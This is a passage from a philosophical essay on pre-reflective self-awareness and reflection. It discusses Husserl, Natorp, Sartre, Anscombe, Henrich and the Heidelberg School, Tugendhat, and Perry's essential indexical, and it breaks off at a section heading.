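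Toine Kortooms defends the Bernau account by putting "object" in inverted commas, so that it means something marginal that nobody has yet grasped. Zahavi calls this hopeless. He says that for Husserl, an object stays the same while its appearances vary, and that an experience does this only in reflection. But the woman's hearing of C seems to do this even without reflection. It appears as present while C sounds, as just past while D sounds, and as further past while E sounds. Zahavi could answer that it counts as the same thing for her only once she can return to it again and again, as Husserl suggests in a later manuscript. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement much smaller. Zahavi himself allows that his dispute with Brough and Sokolowski may partly be about terminology.

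The dependence claim doesn't depend on which reading is right, because on both, the person was already aware of the experience before reflecting on it. If everything conscious had to be an object, the flow would have to be one too, and it would need another flow to appear in, and so on without end. Defenders of the three-level account must therefore accept that the flow, at least, is conscious without being an object.

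### Natorp's challenge

Husserl based his claims about unreflected experience on reflection. The neo-Kantian philosopher Paul Natorp had raised a difficulty for any such method in his *Einleitung in die Psychologie nach kritischer Methode* (1888). Natorp argued that a subject is someone to whom things appear. Whatever a person examines in reflection appears to her as an object, so she misses the subject she was looking for.

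Husserl accepted part of this. Nobili shows that in the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl grants that reflection essentially changes an act, since "we no longer live in it". For example, a woman who describes her hearing will say "I hear a tone", as if a relation to an "I" had already been part of the hearing. At the time, Husserl thought that reflection had added this relation.

The lectures on time add that when a person reflects on an experience, it takes on a new mode of being, in that it now stands out from everything around it. Husserl denies that the experience reflected on is just the old one with a glance added, but she still finds it as something that was there before she turned to it. Retention also gives her something to compare it with. If she begins to reflect while the note E sounds, she still retains her hearing of C and D. Husserl claims that she can even notice differences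 between the original flow and the retained one. He also claims that every objection to the method of reflection comes from ignorance of how consciousness is built.

That is too confident, because the comparison is itself an act of reflection, and anyone who distrusts reflection will distrust it too. But to know that reflection falsifies experience, the critic would have to know what experience was like beforehand, and it is hard to see how he could find out without relying on reflection or on something it has retained. So Husserl's more modest claim, that reflection alters experience without simply falsifying it, is easier to defend than the claim that reflection always distorts experience.

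Natorp was closer to the truth about the subject. Zahavi grants that an act of reflection never grasps itself. While the woman reflects on her hearing, she lives through the reflecting without observing it. A moment later she can reflect on that act too, but only in a new act, which she again lives through without observing.

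## Sartre, 1936 to 1943, and the awareness that makes reflection possible

In 1900 Husserl held that people live through their experiences without having them as objects, but he gave up this view in the Bernau manuscripts. Jean-Paul Sartre, who spent a year in Berlin studying Husserl in the early 1930s, kept the earlier idea. In *The Transcendence of the Ego* (1937), he used it to argue against Husserl's belief in an "I" behind every experience. In *L'Être et le Néant* (1943, *Being and Nothingness*), he gave a regress argument that self-awareness cannot be a kind of knowledge.

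### Why "of" is in brackets

Sartre starts from Husserl's principle that all consciousness is consciousness of something. A man who looks at a table is conscious of a thing out in the room. Sartre calls this consciousness positional (or "thetic") because the table is its object. He adds that every positional consciousness of an object is also a non-positional consciousness of itself. The man is aware of seeing the table, but his seeing isn't a second object of his awareness.

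When the man reflects on his seeing, he can judge it, or be proud or ashamed of it. He cannot do this while he is only looking at the table, because the table is then the only object of his awareness.

The French for self-consciousness is *conscience de soi*, "consciousness of self". Sartre thought that the "of" suggests a knower separate from what is known, so he wrote *conscience (de) soi* and explained that the bracketed word is there only for the grammar. Williford takes "positional" to mean "directed at something", so non-positional consciousness is not directed at anything. On this reading, understanding Sartre requires understanding what "(of)" means.

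Sartre compares self-awareness to the three dimensions of a solid body, which could not exist without them. But he mostly explains what self-awareness is not. In his view, a pleasure does not exist first and then become conscious, as if a beam of light had fallen on it. Nor does consciousness exist first and then take on the pleasure, as water takes on a dye. He also holds that the pleasure is more than the awareness of it.

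Gennaro (2015), in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, adopts a simpler reading from Kathleen Wider, on which a person is non-positionally conscious of anything in her field of awareness that she isn't attending to. He reports that he finds no such background awareness of his own experience when his attention is on the world. But on this reading people would be non-positionally conscious of a refrigerator's unnoticed hum, which is an object. Sartre claims that the experience isn't an object at all, so he wouldn't expect Gennaro to find it in the background, though he still needs some other evidence that the awareness exists.

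### Counting cigarettes

In Sartre's example, a man counts the cigarettes in his case and finds twelve. Their number seems to him a fact about the cigarettes, and he may give no thought to his counting. But if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre concludes that he was non-positionally conscious of counting all along. His answer also covers the earlier stages of the count, on which he never reflected.

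Later philosophers have built a general argument on ready answers like this one. But another explanation of the man's answer is that he knows he is counting because he set out to count. Elizabeth Anscombe called such knowledge of one's own actions practical knowledge, and thought that it doesn't rest on evidence. He could have it without having been aware of any *experience* of counting. This explanation doesn't apply to the woman with the headache, because she never set out to have one, but that difference also means we can conclude little about her from the cigarette example.

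Sartre also argues that to reach twelve, the man has to treat each cigarette as the next in a single count. Sartre thinks the aim of reaching twelve can connect these steps only if the man is aware of it, so "in order to count, it is necessary to be conscious of counting". But a turnstile keeps a running total without being aware of anything. Sartre could reply that no total appears to a turnstile. This is true, but it shows only that the man is conscious of the cigarettes as seven so far with more to come, which is still consciousness of cigarettes rather than of counting.

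Sartre also cites Jean Piaget's finding that children who can add cannot explain afterwards how they did it. He uses this finding against the philosopher Alain's view that to know is to know that one knows. It fits awkwardly with the cigarette example, because Sartre treats the children's failure to answer as a sign of what they lacked and the man's success as a sign of what he had. The two cases are compatible if the children could say *that* they were adding but not *how*, but then non-positional awareness of an activity may include very little about it.

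### An endless series, an unknown knower, or a mistake

Before he comes to the regress, Sartre argues that anyone who is conscious of a table must be conscious of being so. Otherwise her consciousness of the table would be ignorant of itself, and so unconscious, "which is absurd". He then asks whether this awareness could be a form of knowledge:

1. Someone who is conscious of a table is aware of being conscious of it.
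2. Suppose that this awareness is knowledge, and that all knowledge involves a knower and something else that is known.
3. Then the knower can become known only through another knower, and so on.
4. Either the series never ends, or it stops at a knower that is itself unknown.
5. An endless series is absurd.
6. If the series stops at an unknown knower, the whole of it "falls into the unknown".
7. Therefore the supposition in premise 2 is false, and self-awareness is not a relation of knower to known.

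Few philosophers would defend an endless series, so the argument depends mainly on premise 6. That premise is false if taken literally. A guard watching a street from a dark room sees the street even though nobody sees the guard. Similarly, a knower that is itself unknown could make the earlier states in the series known.

Gennaro prefers this option. He agrees with Sartre that a regress would follow if every conscious state needed another *conscious* state directed at it, but he thinks the further awareness is normally unconscious. He suggests understanding Sartre's non-positional awareness as an unconscious part of a conscious state, directed at the rest of that state.

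Sartre would have called this absurd, but his argument uses "unconscious" in two senses. If a woman sees a table without being aware of seeing it, her seeing is unconscious in the sense that she isn't aware of it. It doesn't follow that she is unconscious of the table, and only that would contradict saying that she sees it consciously. To get the contradiction, Sartre has to assume that a conscious state is one the person is aware of, which Dretske rejects.

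Sartre also objected to the unconscious more broadly, arguing that Freud's version of it could not explain self-deception. Gennaro (2002), in *Jean-Paul Sartre and the HOT Theory of Consciousness*, reports Ivan Soll's reply that Freud also introduced the unconscious to explain dreams, memory and neurotic symptoms, so failing to explain self-deception would not be enough to refute it. Soll adds that Sartre associated the unconscious with a determinism that would threaten human freedom. This may explain why Sartre disliked the idea, but it is not evidence against an unconscious awareness at the end of the series.

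There is a better defence of premise 6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, phenomenologists accept that an unconscious state could stop the regress but object that it would explain nothing, much as Husserl objected to an unconscious second flow. This is a serious difficulty for Gennaro's option but doesn't make it absurd. Sartre also leaves a good deal unexplained, since he describes self-awareness as the only way consciousness can exist but doesn't say why anything exists in that way. He is entitled to prefer his own option, but he hasn't ruled out an unknown knower.

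Sartre also hasn't ruled out Brentano's view. In premise 2, he assumes that the knower and the known are always distinct. For Brentano, a single act of hearing has itself as an object, so it would be both knower and known, and no third term would be needed. Sartre needs a separate argument that nothing can be its own object.

The argument also doesn't establish the dependence claim, which Sartre asserts in the same passage when he says that non-reflective consciousness makes reflection possible. Suppose the woman reflects on her headache. The regress stops if she is aware of her *reflecting* without a further act, which is how Sartre stops it in the earlier essay. But this doesn't settle whether she was aware of the headache before she reflected on it, and Sartre's answer to that question comes from premise 1.

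Sartre discusses a case very like hers. In a passage that Gennaro quotes, a reader becomes absorbed and "forgets" his pain. Sartre says the pain has not disappeared, because if the reader later reflects on it, he will find it as something that had always been there. Gennaro thinks Sartre seems to be admitting that unconscious pain exists. Sartre more likely meant a pain that the reader lived through without *knowing* it, since he reserves "knowledge" for positional consciousness. In either case the evidence is weak, because Sartre says the "I" also appears as having been there before anyone was conscious of it, yet he denies that it was part of the earlier experience.

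### No "I" on the way to the tram

Husserl came to believe that a person's experiences form a unity, and are hers, because they all belong to one "I". Sartre replies that the "I" isn't needed to explain either fact, because Husserl's own account of retention already explains how experiences are unified over time, and each stream of consciousness is distinct from every other without an "I".

Sartre also thinks that an "I" in consciousness would cut through it "like an opaque blade". He holds that nothing in consciousness is hidden from it, whereas there is always more to find out about an "I". Sarah Richmond, who introduces the English translation of Sartre's essay, objects that he asserts this transparency of consciousness without showing how anyone knows of it.

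Sartre's evidence from experience is more persuasive. When he runs after a tram, he is conscious of a tram that he has to catch, and he is non-positionally conscious of this consciousness, but he finds no "I" in it. Reflection can't confirm this, because an "I" appears whenever he reflects. He therefore relies on a special use of memory. After being absorbed in a novel, he tries to recall reading it while keeping his attention on the characters rather than himself. He finds that he was conscious of the book and its heroes, but there was no "I".

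Richmond doubts that anyone can recall an experience on purpose, for the sake of a philosophical argument, without reflecting on it. Sartre concedes that such a memory isn't certain, but points out that the reflective memory "I was reading" isn't certain either, and that even Husserl thought reflection alters experience. This is a fair reply, but both memories remain doubtful, and we can choose between them only by the theoretical arguments.

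When the "I" does appear, Sartre thinks it is an object. Suppose he sees Peter and feels revulsion. On reflection he can be certain of the revulsion, but he may also conclude that he hates Peter, and hatred goes far beyond what he feels now. He believes he has hated Peter for a long time and will go on hating him, even while busy with other things. He takes his revulsion as a sign of this hatred, and he could be wrong. The ego unites such states with his actions and character traits. He is no more certain of it than of the hatred, and other people can know it too.

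### What "self" means

Sartre therefore treats the "self" in "self-awareness" as a reflexive pronoun, like the *se* in *il s'ennuie*, "he is bored" (literally "he bores himself"). It refers back to the subject without naming an ego or any other extra thing inside him. When the man answers "I am counting", the "I" comes in with reflection. Before that, he had only an awareness of the counting, which is the weak kind of self-consciousness.

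*Does Consciousness Necessitate Self-Awareness?* (2015) goes further, arguing that one of Sartre's main goals in the essay was to show that conscious states need not involve self-awareness. That reading is right if self-awareness means awareness of an ego. Otherwise it is hard to reconcile with Sartre's statement in the essay that consciousness exists only as consciousness of itself.

In 1937 Sartre called unreflective consciousness "impersonal", but by 1943 he thought that this needed qualifying. In *Being and Nothingness* he says that a being is personal because it is present to itself, and that the ego is only a sign of this. But being present to oneself seems to require some separation. A man who is aware that his belief is only a belief no longer simply believes, and Sartre calls this "troubled belief". Yet in the book's introduction he writes that "consciousness of self is not dual".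 He tries to keep both claims by speaking of "a duality which is unity".

*Reflexivity, Agency and Normativity* treats the introduction's account of self-consciousness as raising a problem without solving it, and the later pages don't clearly solve it either. If the separation is real, we can ask how a person is aware that the two sides are one, and if it isn't, it's unclear what "presence" adds.

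### Anscombe and the word "I"

If unreflective awareness contains no "I", it is hard to see how such awareness could enable anyone to think "I am counting". Li (2025) brings out this difficulty in *'Subjectless' Subjectivity* by comparing Sartre with Anscombe, who argued that "I" does not refer to anything.

Anscombe imagines a society in which everyone has the letter "A" on their wrist and uses it as a name for themselves. To report that A is sitting, a person has to look at the body with that wrist, whereas people can say "I am sitting" without looking for anyone. She also imagines someone floating in tepid water, numb all over and unable to see or speak, who can still think "I won't let this happen again!" Anscombe argues that if "I" referred to something here, it would have to be a purely mental ego, since the person cannot sense their body. She rejects such egos and concludes that "I"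 does not refer and that the self-consciousness it expresses is "subjectless". Her argument about the numb person is doubtful, since people can refer to many things that they aren't currently sensing.

Li notes that Anscombe and Sartre both seem to leave the subject out. Sartre had said that someone who reflects on seeing a chair can be certain only that "there is consciousness of this chair", and not that an "I" is conscious of it. Li finds an answer in the presence to self that Sartre described in 1943. When someone says "I see an apple", the "I" expresses how she experiences the apple. Li explains this with Zahavi's notion of for-me-ness. The experience is hers from the start, although she isn't aware of herself as an object.

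This explains why she doesn't have to look for anyone before she says "I", but not how her thought comes to be about one person in particular. Suppose the man with the cigarettes thinks "I am counting", and then learns that he is the man by the window. He can infer that the man by the window is counting only if "I" and "the man by the window" refer to the same person. Everyone's experience is present to the person who has it, so the presence of his experience to him can't be what singles him out.

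Sartre's account of the body, which Li also discusses, is more helpful here. The man sees the case as near and to his left, and it has that position only in relation to his body. He isn't looking at his body, but he sees everything else from where it is. His unreflective awareness therefore already involves a particular living person, whom others can see at the window.

Li thinks that whether "I" refers is largely a matter of how we choose to use the word "refer". The inference about the man by the window suggests that the question is more substantive than that. Béatrice Longuenesse, whom Li criticises, holds that "I" does refer, and that non-positional awareness gives people a special way of referring to themselves. Sartre could accept this, because he denied only that there is an ego in unreflective experience, not that a man who says "I am counting" is talking about himself.

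## The Heidelberg School, 1966 to 1991, and the charge of circularity

For Sartre, the "I" first appears when a person reflects. The German philosopher Dieter Henrich argued that reflection could never give a person an "I" unless she was already familiar with herself. He made this argument in *Fichtes ursprüngliche Einsicht* (1966, "Fichte's Original Insight") and credited it to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who had reworked Kant's philosophy in the 1790s. Gaspar and Santoro (2021) call the essay a watershed in the introduction to their Portuguese translation, published in *Revista de Estud(i)os sobre Fichte*.

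Konrad Cramer, Ulrich Pothast and Manfred Frank took the argument further. Ernst Tugendhat, who thought they were mistaken, named them the Heidelberg School in 1979, after the city where Henrich held his seminars. Frank, in *Why should we think that self-consciousness is non-reflective?*, recalls that Henrich saw at once how close Hector-Neri Castañeda and Sydney Shoemaker had come to the same conclusions in America, and included their work in the reader for his students. Few English-speaking philosophers returned the interest. Frank blames Henrich's difficult style and his habit of arguing through the history of philosophy.

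### Fichte's complaint

Descartes used self-consciousness to secure the certainty of knowledge, and Kant used it to explain how people make judgments. Henrich thought that hardly anyone before Fichte had asked how self-consciousness itself is possible. In his view, earlier philosophers took for granted the reflection theory, in which a subject becomes her own object by turning her thinking back from other things to herself.

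Fichte objected in 1797 that this procedure presupposes a subject but never reaches it. If someone becomes conscious of their consciousness by making it an object, it must be an object for a further consciousness. To become conscious of that one, they must make it an object too, and so on without end. Fichte thought that every earlier system, even Kant's, rested on this sophistry, and he concluded that consciousness must be aware of itself immediately.

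This is the consciousness regress again. Henrich quotes it with approval, but his essay became known for a different charge, that the reflection theory is circular because it assumes the self-awareness it is meant to explain. He reaches this charge by asking two questions about the theory.

### Who turns back?

Henrich asks what sort of subject turns back on itself in reflection. He uses "I" only for a subject that has already grasped itself. Suppose a child first becomes self-conscious by reflecting. If she was an "I" before she reflected, she was already self-conscious, and the theory hasn't explained how she became so. If she wasn't an "I", she can't find one by reflecting either, because what she finds has to be identical with the one who is reflecting.

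In Henrich's view, reflection makes explicit what a person already knows about herself, but it can't explain how she came to know it.

The weak point is the second half of the dilemma. A man becomes a husband by marrying, and he is the same man before and after. Similarly, a child who wasn't yet self-conscious might become so by reflecting, and the one she found would still be herself. Henrich would answer that an "I" exists only in knowing itself, so nothing exists beforehand that could become one. But this is a substantial claim about what people are, and a reflection theorist who thinks that people are living bodies has no reason to accept it.

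Henrich (1971), in *Self-consciousness, a critical introduction to a theory*, argues instead that reflection is an activity that the "I" must start spontaneously, conscious of what it is doing while it does it (quoted in Sá Pereira, 2021, *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*). This avoids the problem about identity, but it makes all reflection sound deliberate, when a toothache can turn a woman's thoughts to her own pain before she has decided to reflect.

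### Recognising oneself

Henrich also asks what the subject knows once she has turned back. She must know that her object is herself, because someone can have himself as an object without realizing it. In Goethe's *Faust*, Mephistopheles bewitches some drinkers in a cellar, and as Henrich tells the story, they put their knives to their own noses, which they take for grapes.

Being told would not help them either. Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, imagines a shopper who sees a figure on a security monitor and knows it is her because she recognises her own hairstyle or gestures. If a guard said "That's you" instead, she would still have to understand that he meant her.

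Cramer gave this part of the objection its clearest form in 1974. Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, quotes the passage, which we can set out as follows:

1. In reflection, a subject has herself as her object, and knows that she does.
2. She can know this only by knowing that she is identical with her object.
3. To know that, she must already know herself as the one who is reflecting.
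4. So reflection cannot be the source of this earlier knowledge.
5. The reflection theory holds that all self-awareness originates in reflection.
6. Therefore the theory presupposes the very knowledge it is meant to explain.

The identification regress is built from much the same materials as Cramer's argument, but the fault is different. In the regress, each piece of self-knowledge depends on another, and the series never ends. Cramer's objection is that the subject's knowledge of herself is both the thing to be explained and part of the explanation. Someone who said that language began when people met and agreed on what their words would mean would be making the same mistake, since those people would have needed a language to hold the meeting. People do agree on the meanings of new words, and they do reflect. The circle shows only that language can't have begun with such agreements, or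 self-knowledge with reflection.

Sá Pereira combines the two faults in a dilemma much like Schear's. If someone needs another reflection to know that they are the one reflecting, the regress begins. If they don't, the theory presupposes self-knowledge. The second option is a problem only for those who think that *all* self-knowledge comes from reflection.

Premise 3 is the questionable one. It implies that the subject first notices something and then works out who it is. But when the woman's friend asks how she is, she may reflect and simply think "I have a headache", without first noticing a headache and wondering whose it is. She would then have nothing to match and would need no earlier knowledge to match it with. Schear's objection to the identification regress therefore applies here unchanged. Henrich and Cramer could agree that people don't find themselves by matching, and add that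 only prior familiarity with oneself makes such a direct thought possible. They may be right, but the circularity argument doesn't prove that such familiarity is needed.

Zahavi restates the argument in terms of mental states instead of subjects. The headache and the act of reflecting on it are different states, so reflecting has to involve recognising that both belong to the same stream of consciousness. He argues that this would be impossible if the act had no awareness of itself. Several philosophers have since used this version against theories on which one mental state makes another conscious by representing it.

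### Fichte's three formulas

Fichte spent years looking for an account of the "I" that would avoid the circle, and Henrich traces his search through three formulas. In 1794 Fichte wrote that the I "posits itself absolutely". On this view, the subject, her activity and her awareness of that activity come into being together, so no subject exists first and then reflects on herself. Henrich compares the activity and the awareness to an electric current and its magnetic field.

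Pothast asked how anyone could perform this act of positing before existing. In the 1966 essay, Henrich had called a similar objection groundless because, on Fichte's account, the I *is* the positing, so nobody has to exist beforehand. This removes the contradiction but hardly clarifies the idea, and Fichte never defined "positing".

Henrich thought the real problem was that something can act on itself without knowing anything. Fichte himself accepted that living things have an activity that returns to itself, and that this doesn't make them an "I". So from 1797 he wrote that the I posits itself *as* positing itself, which means that the I knows what it is doing. But to know itself *as* something, the I needs both a concept of itself and a direct awareness that it exists, and the formula doesn't explain how a single act could produce the two already joined.

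In 1801 Fichte described self-consciousness as an activity into which an eye has been set, so that the seeing now belongs to the activity from the start. Dews thinks Fichte was moving towards the idea that self-consciousness has a ground it can't itself explain, and points out that the formula is a metaphor rather than a theory. Not everyone accepts that Fichte had abandoned the reflection theory. Schick (2021), in *From Being Reflexive to Absolute Reflection*, reads his "absolute I" as a modified version of that theory and defends it against Henrich's objections.

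### Acquaintance that is not a relation

By 1970 Henrich had given up on Fichte's solution too. He proposed that consciousness is acquainted with itself before any reflection and without any act of positing.

Henrich holds that nobody is conscious of anything without also being implicitly acquainted with that consciousness. This acquaintance is actual, not just an ability to reflect. It isn't an achievement, because a person can try to concentrate or to remember but can't try to become conscious. It also doesn't involve concepts, which would come between an experience and the awareness of it. Most radically, Henrich denies that it is a relation, even of an experience to itself.

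That last claim rules out Brentano's view as well as the reflection theory, since Brentano's act of hearing has itself as an object. Zahavi explains the reasoning: every relation seems to involve at least two terms, and something then has to establish that they are the same. But a relation doesn't need two different things. A woman can wash herself, and everything is identical with itself. Mach was looking at himself in the mirror without knowing that he was. So the circularity objection shows that being directed at oneself isn't enough for self-awareness, but not that self-awareness can't be a relation.

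Henrich and Frank themselves came to doubt the claim. They later described self-awareness as a unity of several elements that we can tell apart in thought, though none can exist without the others. Henrich added that we can't take this unity apart or understand how it holds together.

According to Zahavi, Henrich had already acknowledged that it was practically impossible to describe consciousness directly. His reason was much like Natorp's, that attending to self-acquaintance turns it into an object. Henrich therefore infers that people have self-acquaintance from the fact that they reflect, since reflection requires a prior familiarity with oneself. He describes this familiarity mostly by denying that it has the features that caused problems for the reflection theory.

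Henrich didn't think he was merely postulating something, because we all know the difference between being awake and being asleep. This doesn't help much, since Dretske could say that only the person who is awake is conscious of her bedroom. Frank quotes a remark that the poet Novalis made in 1795, "What reflection finds seems to already have been there", and adds that otherwise reflection would have to create consciousness, in something like an act of brainwashing. But how things seem to someone who is already reflecting is weak evidence, for the reason that came up with Sartre's forgotten pain. The argument therefore rests almost entirely on the inference, which is no stronger than Cramer's third premise.

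### Whose acquaintance?

Henrich and Pothast also held that this basic acquaintance contains no "I". Zahavi (2000), in *Self and Consciousness*, gives their three reasons. First, being aware of oneself as an "I" seems to be awareness of an object, which would bring back the circle. Second, an "I" is something that acts, whereas this acquaintance comes before anything a person does. Third, if an "I" *has* an experience, it must be distinct from the experience, so it is hard to see why its awareness of the experience would be *self*-awareness.

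Zahavi replies that these arguments all assume an "I" behind the experience. He describes a passenger puzzled by the sudden anger of a taxi driver. The passenger doesn't have to work out which of the two feelings is his own, because he is aware of the puzzlement in a way he could never be aware of the driver's anger. Zahavi thinks this first-personal awareness of an experience is already a minimal kind of self. But Henrich could accept the example, since he too held that each consciousness has a kind of access to itself that no other has. To that extent, they disagree only about how little can count as a "self".

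The missing "I" is a bigger problem for Henrich's own argument. Cramer's premises require the woman to know that *she* is the one she has found. She cannot get this knowledge from an acquaintance that includes no "I", no concepts and no relation to anything. Even if she had been anonymously acquainted with her headache all afternoon, it would still be unclear how she got from that to "*I* have a headache".

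Sá Pereira makes a similar objection to Sartre and other phenomenologists. Pre-reflective awareness avoids the puzzle because it needs no identification, but the puzzle returns as soon as anyone reflects if reflection still consists in taking oneself as an object and identifying that object as oneself. Zahavi, who is much more sympathetic to the school, also complains that it says little about reflection, and asks how something supposedly simple could divide into a part that reflects and a part reflected on. If nobody can explain how pre-reflective awareness makes reflection possible, we have little reason to believe that reflection depends on it.

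Henrich saw the problem and kept changing his theory, in stages that Dews describes. In 1970 Henrich distinguished consciousness, as an anonymous medium, from the self, an active principle that organises what appears in the medium, for instance by directing attention. He soon found that this made the self's awareness of itself derive from the medium, so he added a third factor, a formal idea of being related to oneself. But such an idea explains neither how a person becomes aware of being one particular individual nor why someone who thinks "I am happy" can't be mistaken about who she means. During the 1970s he concluded that every attempt to explain how people ascribe this relation to themselves would be circular, and that self-consciousness is a basic fact, as the meaning of truth may be.

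Treating self-awareness as basic is legitimate, but it weakens the original charge of circularity. If every explanation of self-consciousness is circular, the reflection theory is no worse than its competitors in that respect. Its defenders could also stop claiming to explain where self-awareness comes from, and treat it as a basic fact that acts of reflection are aware of their subject. Henrich would then need another argument to show that basic self-awareness comes before reflection.

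### Tugendhat's objection

In his lectures *Selbstbewußtsein und Selbstbestimmung* (1979, *Self-Consciousness and Self-Determination*), Tugendhat argued that the difficulties Henrich had raised showed the whole tradition to be mistaken. In his view, philosophers had modelled self-knowledge on a subject facing an object, and had then tried to make the two identical. He agreed that the resulting puzzle was insoluble, but blamed "the absurdity of the basic approach".

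His alternative starts from knowledge in general. Strictly speaking, he says, people know *that* a table has certain properties; they don't know the table itself. In the same way, the woman knows that she has a headache, but she doesn't know the headache itself or an inner object called her self. All such self-knowledge has the form "I know that I φ", where "φ" stands for a mental state.

The word "I" occurs twice in that sentence, and Henrich would ask how she knows that it refers to the same person both times. Tugendhat answers that she has nothing to find out, just as no one has to find out that A = A. She uses "I" to refer to a person whom *others* can pick out, without picking anyone out herself, and her statement "I have a headache" is true exactly when her friend could truly say "She has a headache".

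Members of the school and its sympathisers made several replies. Zahavi objects that Tugendhat merely replaces a relation between a subject and an object with one between a person and a proposition, and never explains why the new relation should amount to self-awareness. He also asks how the account applies to infants and animals, which lack language. Tugendhat was vague about whether anyone can grasp a proposition without language, and suggested that self-awareness becomes conscious only when a person puts it into words. Zahavi cites developmental psychologists who think infants have some experience of themselves from birth.

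Sá Pereira tells a story about a man called Ernst, who leaves a message on his mother's answering machine saying that he is in pain. Later, when the pain has gone and he has forgotten it, he plays the message back and doesn't recognise his own voice. He knows that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so he accepts that the speaker was in pain, but he doesn't realise that he was the speaker. A person can therefore know the rule for "I" without knowing that, in a particular case, it refers to him.

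Tugendhat's answer is that he was concerned with people who *say* "I", and when Ernst spoke into the telephone, he didn't have to work out who was in pain. This leaves open how Ernst learned to use the word. Sá Pereira thinks that a child must have some primitive notion of herself before she can master the rule. That isn't obvious, since a child may learn to say "I'm hungry" in situations where she used to cry, and she never had to establish who was crying.

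Henrich replied in print only in 1989. As Dews reports the reply, the woman has to know that her friend could say "She has a headache" about her. Her friend, in turn, would be regarding her as someone who knows this and isn't just making noises. So she has to imagine her friend imagining her as imagining this, and so on. It is hard to believe that people need such thoughts to complain of a headache, so the regress seems avoidable. Henrich has a better underlying point, which is that even if the woman's statement and her friend's are true together, this doesn't explain how the woman knows that her friend's "she" means *her*.

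Tugendhat's objection succeeds against the charge of circularity because it describes a kind of self-knowledge that involves no matching, but it doesn't show that there is no pre-reflective awareness. "I know that I have a headache" describes the woman once she has a thought about her headache, and Tugendhat's analysis doesn't establish what she experienced that afternoon before she had the thought.

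### Time, the body and the world

Zahavi thinks Tugendhat's attack misses its target, but he is disappointed with how little the school built on its criticism of the reflection theory. He finds that it neglected nine topics, including time, the body and awareness of the world.

A theory of self-awareness should explain how the woman can remember yesterday's headache as her own. Zahavi suspects that even her awareness of today's headache depends on the way experience extends through time, as Husserl thought. The theory should also cover her body, which she feels from within and other people can see. Otherwise it can't explain how she understands that she, who feels the headache, is also the woman her friend is looking at. Henrich acknowledged that consciousness is aware of itself and related to the world at the same time, and that neither comes first, but he didn't examine how the two are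 connected.

Zahavi objects that the school treats self-awareness in the abstract, when it always belongs to experiences that last, that are about something and that a person with a body has. He doesn't require a theory of self-awareness to explain everything else too. His objection doesn't affect the charge of circularity, but it does count against Henrich's early claim that self-acquaintance has no inner structure. If Husserl is right about melodies, someone who is aware of hearing one is aware of both what she is hearing now and what she has just heard, so her self-awareness has a structure.

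### The revision of 2022

In 2022 Frank revised the Heidelberg account by separating two kinds of self-consciousness that he thinks philosophers usually treat as one. The first, which requires concepts, is awareness of oneself as the "I" who is in a certain state. The second is an anonymous pre-reflective awareness of consciousness itself, which includes no information about whose consciousness it is. "It hurts" expresses this second kind better than "I am in pain".

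Frank uses Mach's mistake about the mirror to show the difference. Mach's perception of the shabby man was conscious in the anonymous sense, and his only failure was not recognizing the man as himself. In Frank's view the anonymous kind is the basis of the other, because even the thought "I am counting" is conscious only because it belongs to a wider field of anonymous awareness. Frank no longer describes this awareness as a relation of acquaintance, since subject and object are not yet distinct in it. But by then Henrich had come to find his own egoless model artificial and had returned to the view that self-consciousness is a relation to oneself as an "I".

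The distinction resolves the tension in the older account, which used an anonymous acquaintance to answer a question about who someone is. But it also removes one argument for that acquaintance. Cramer's circle is about how a subject knows that she has found *herself*, and an awareness with no information about whose it is can't be the earlier knowledge that his premises require. Frank can still appeal to Fichte's regress, together with the assumption that a person is aware of each of her conscious states, which Dretske rejects.

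Frank admits that it is still difficult to explain how the undivided awareness connects to thoughts about oneself, which do involve a relation. He suggests that this awareness may sustain the unity a person knows when she thinks "I". But someone who feels only an anonymous pain needs something more before she can think that she is the one in pain. On Frank's account, she needs concepts, among other things, and having the concept of an "I" doesn't tell her which person she is.

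## Shoemaker, 1968, and self-knowledge without identification

Ernst Mach had made a similar mistake before the one on the streetcar. As a young man, he was passing a shop that sold mirrors when he saw a face in profile that he found repulsive. He then realised that it was his own, reflected in two mirrors set at an angle to each other. After the streetcar incident, he concluded that he knew the look of his class better than his own.

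*Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness* stresses that perceiving what is in fact oneself is not yet self-consciousness. A better view wouldn't have helped Mach recognize himself, since it would only have shown him more of the schoolmaster's appearance.

A person can think about himself without realising it in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who knew of a prophecy about the son of Laius long before he knew that it was about him. Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed that ordinary English does not mark the difference. "Mach believes that he is shabby" is true in one sense while Mach is still looking at the stranger, because he believes it of a man who is in fact Mach, but in another sense it becomes true only when he recognises himself. Castañeda wrote "he\*" for the second sense. Mach himself would express that belief with the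 word "I", which Castañeda held could not be defined by any other expressions.

### The shopper with the torn sack

The best-known illustration is in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where or when. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

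He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. What he came to believe was "I am making a mess". Perry tries to put something else in place of "I":

- "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had believed that he was de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it equally well.
- "The only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi is making a mess" needs the same kind of addition. And suppose he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. The description would no longer fit him, so this belief would be false, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

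A longer description would not help, because he would still have to believe that *he* was the person it described. In David Lewis's extreme case, two gods know every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that Perry's story shows nothing special about "I". A woman waiting at an airport for Jones will signal to a man only if she believes that he is Jones, so names are hard to replace too. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), a revision of her 1990 essay, Ruth Millikan denies that people who act must in general take account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry replies that critics have misread him. He had claimed that some information, such as why he stopped, is hard to convey without an indexical, not that an inner "I" had moved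 him to act.

However this dispute about action is settled, nobody can infer "I am making a mess" from "that shopper is making a mess" without also believing "I am that shopper". Cappelen and Dever's traveller likewise needs to believe "I am Jones".

### What identifying oneself requires

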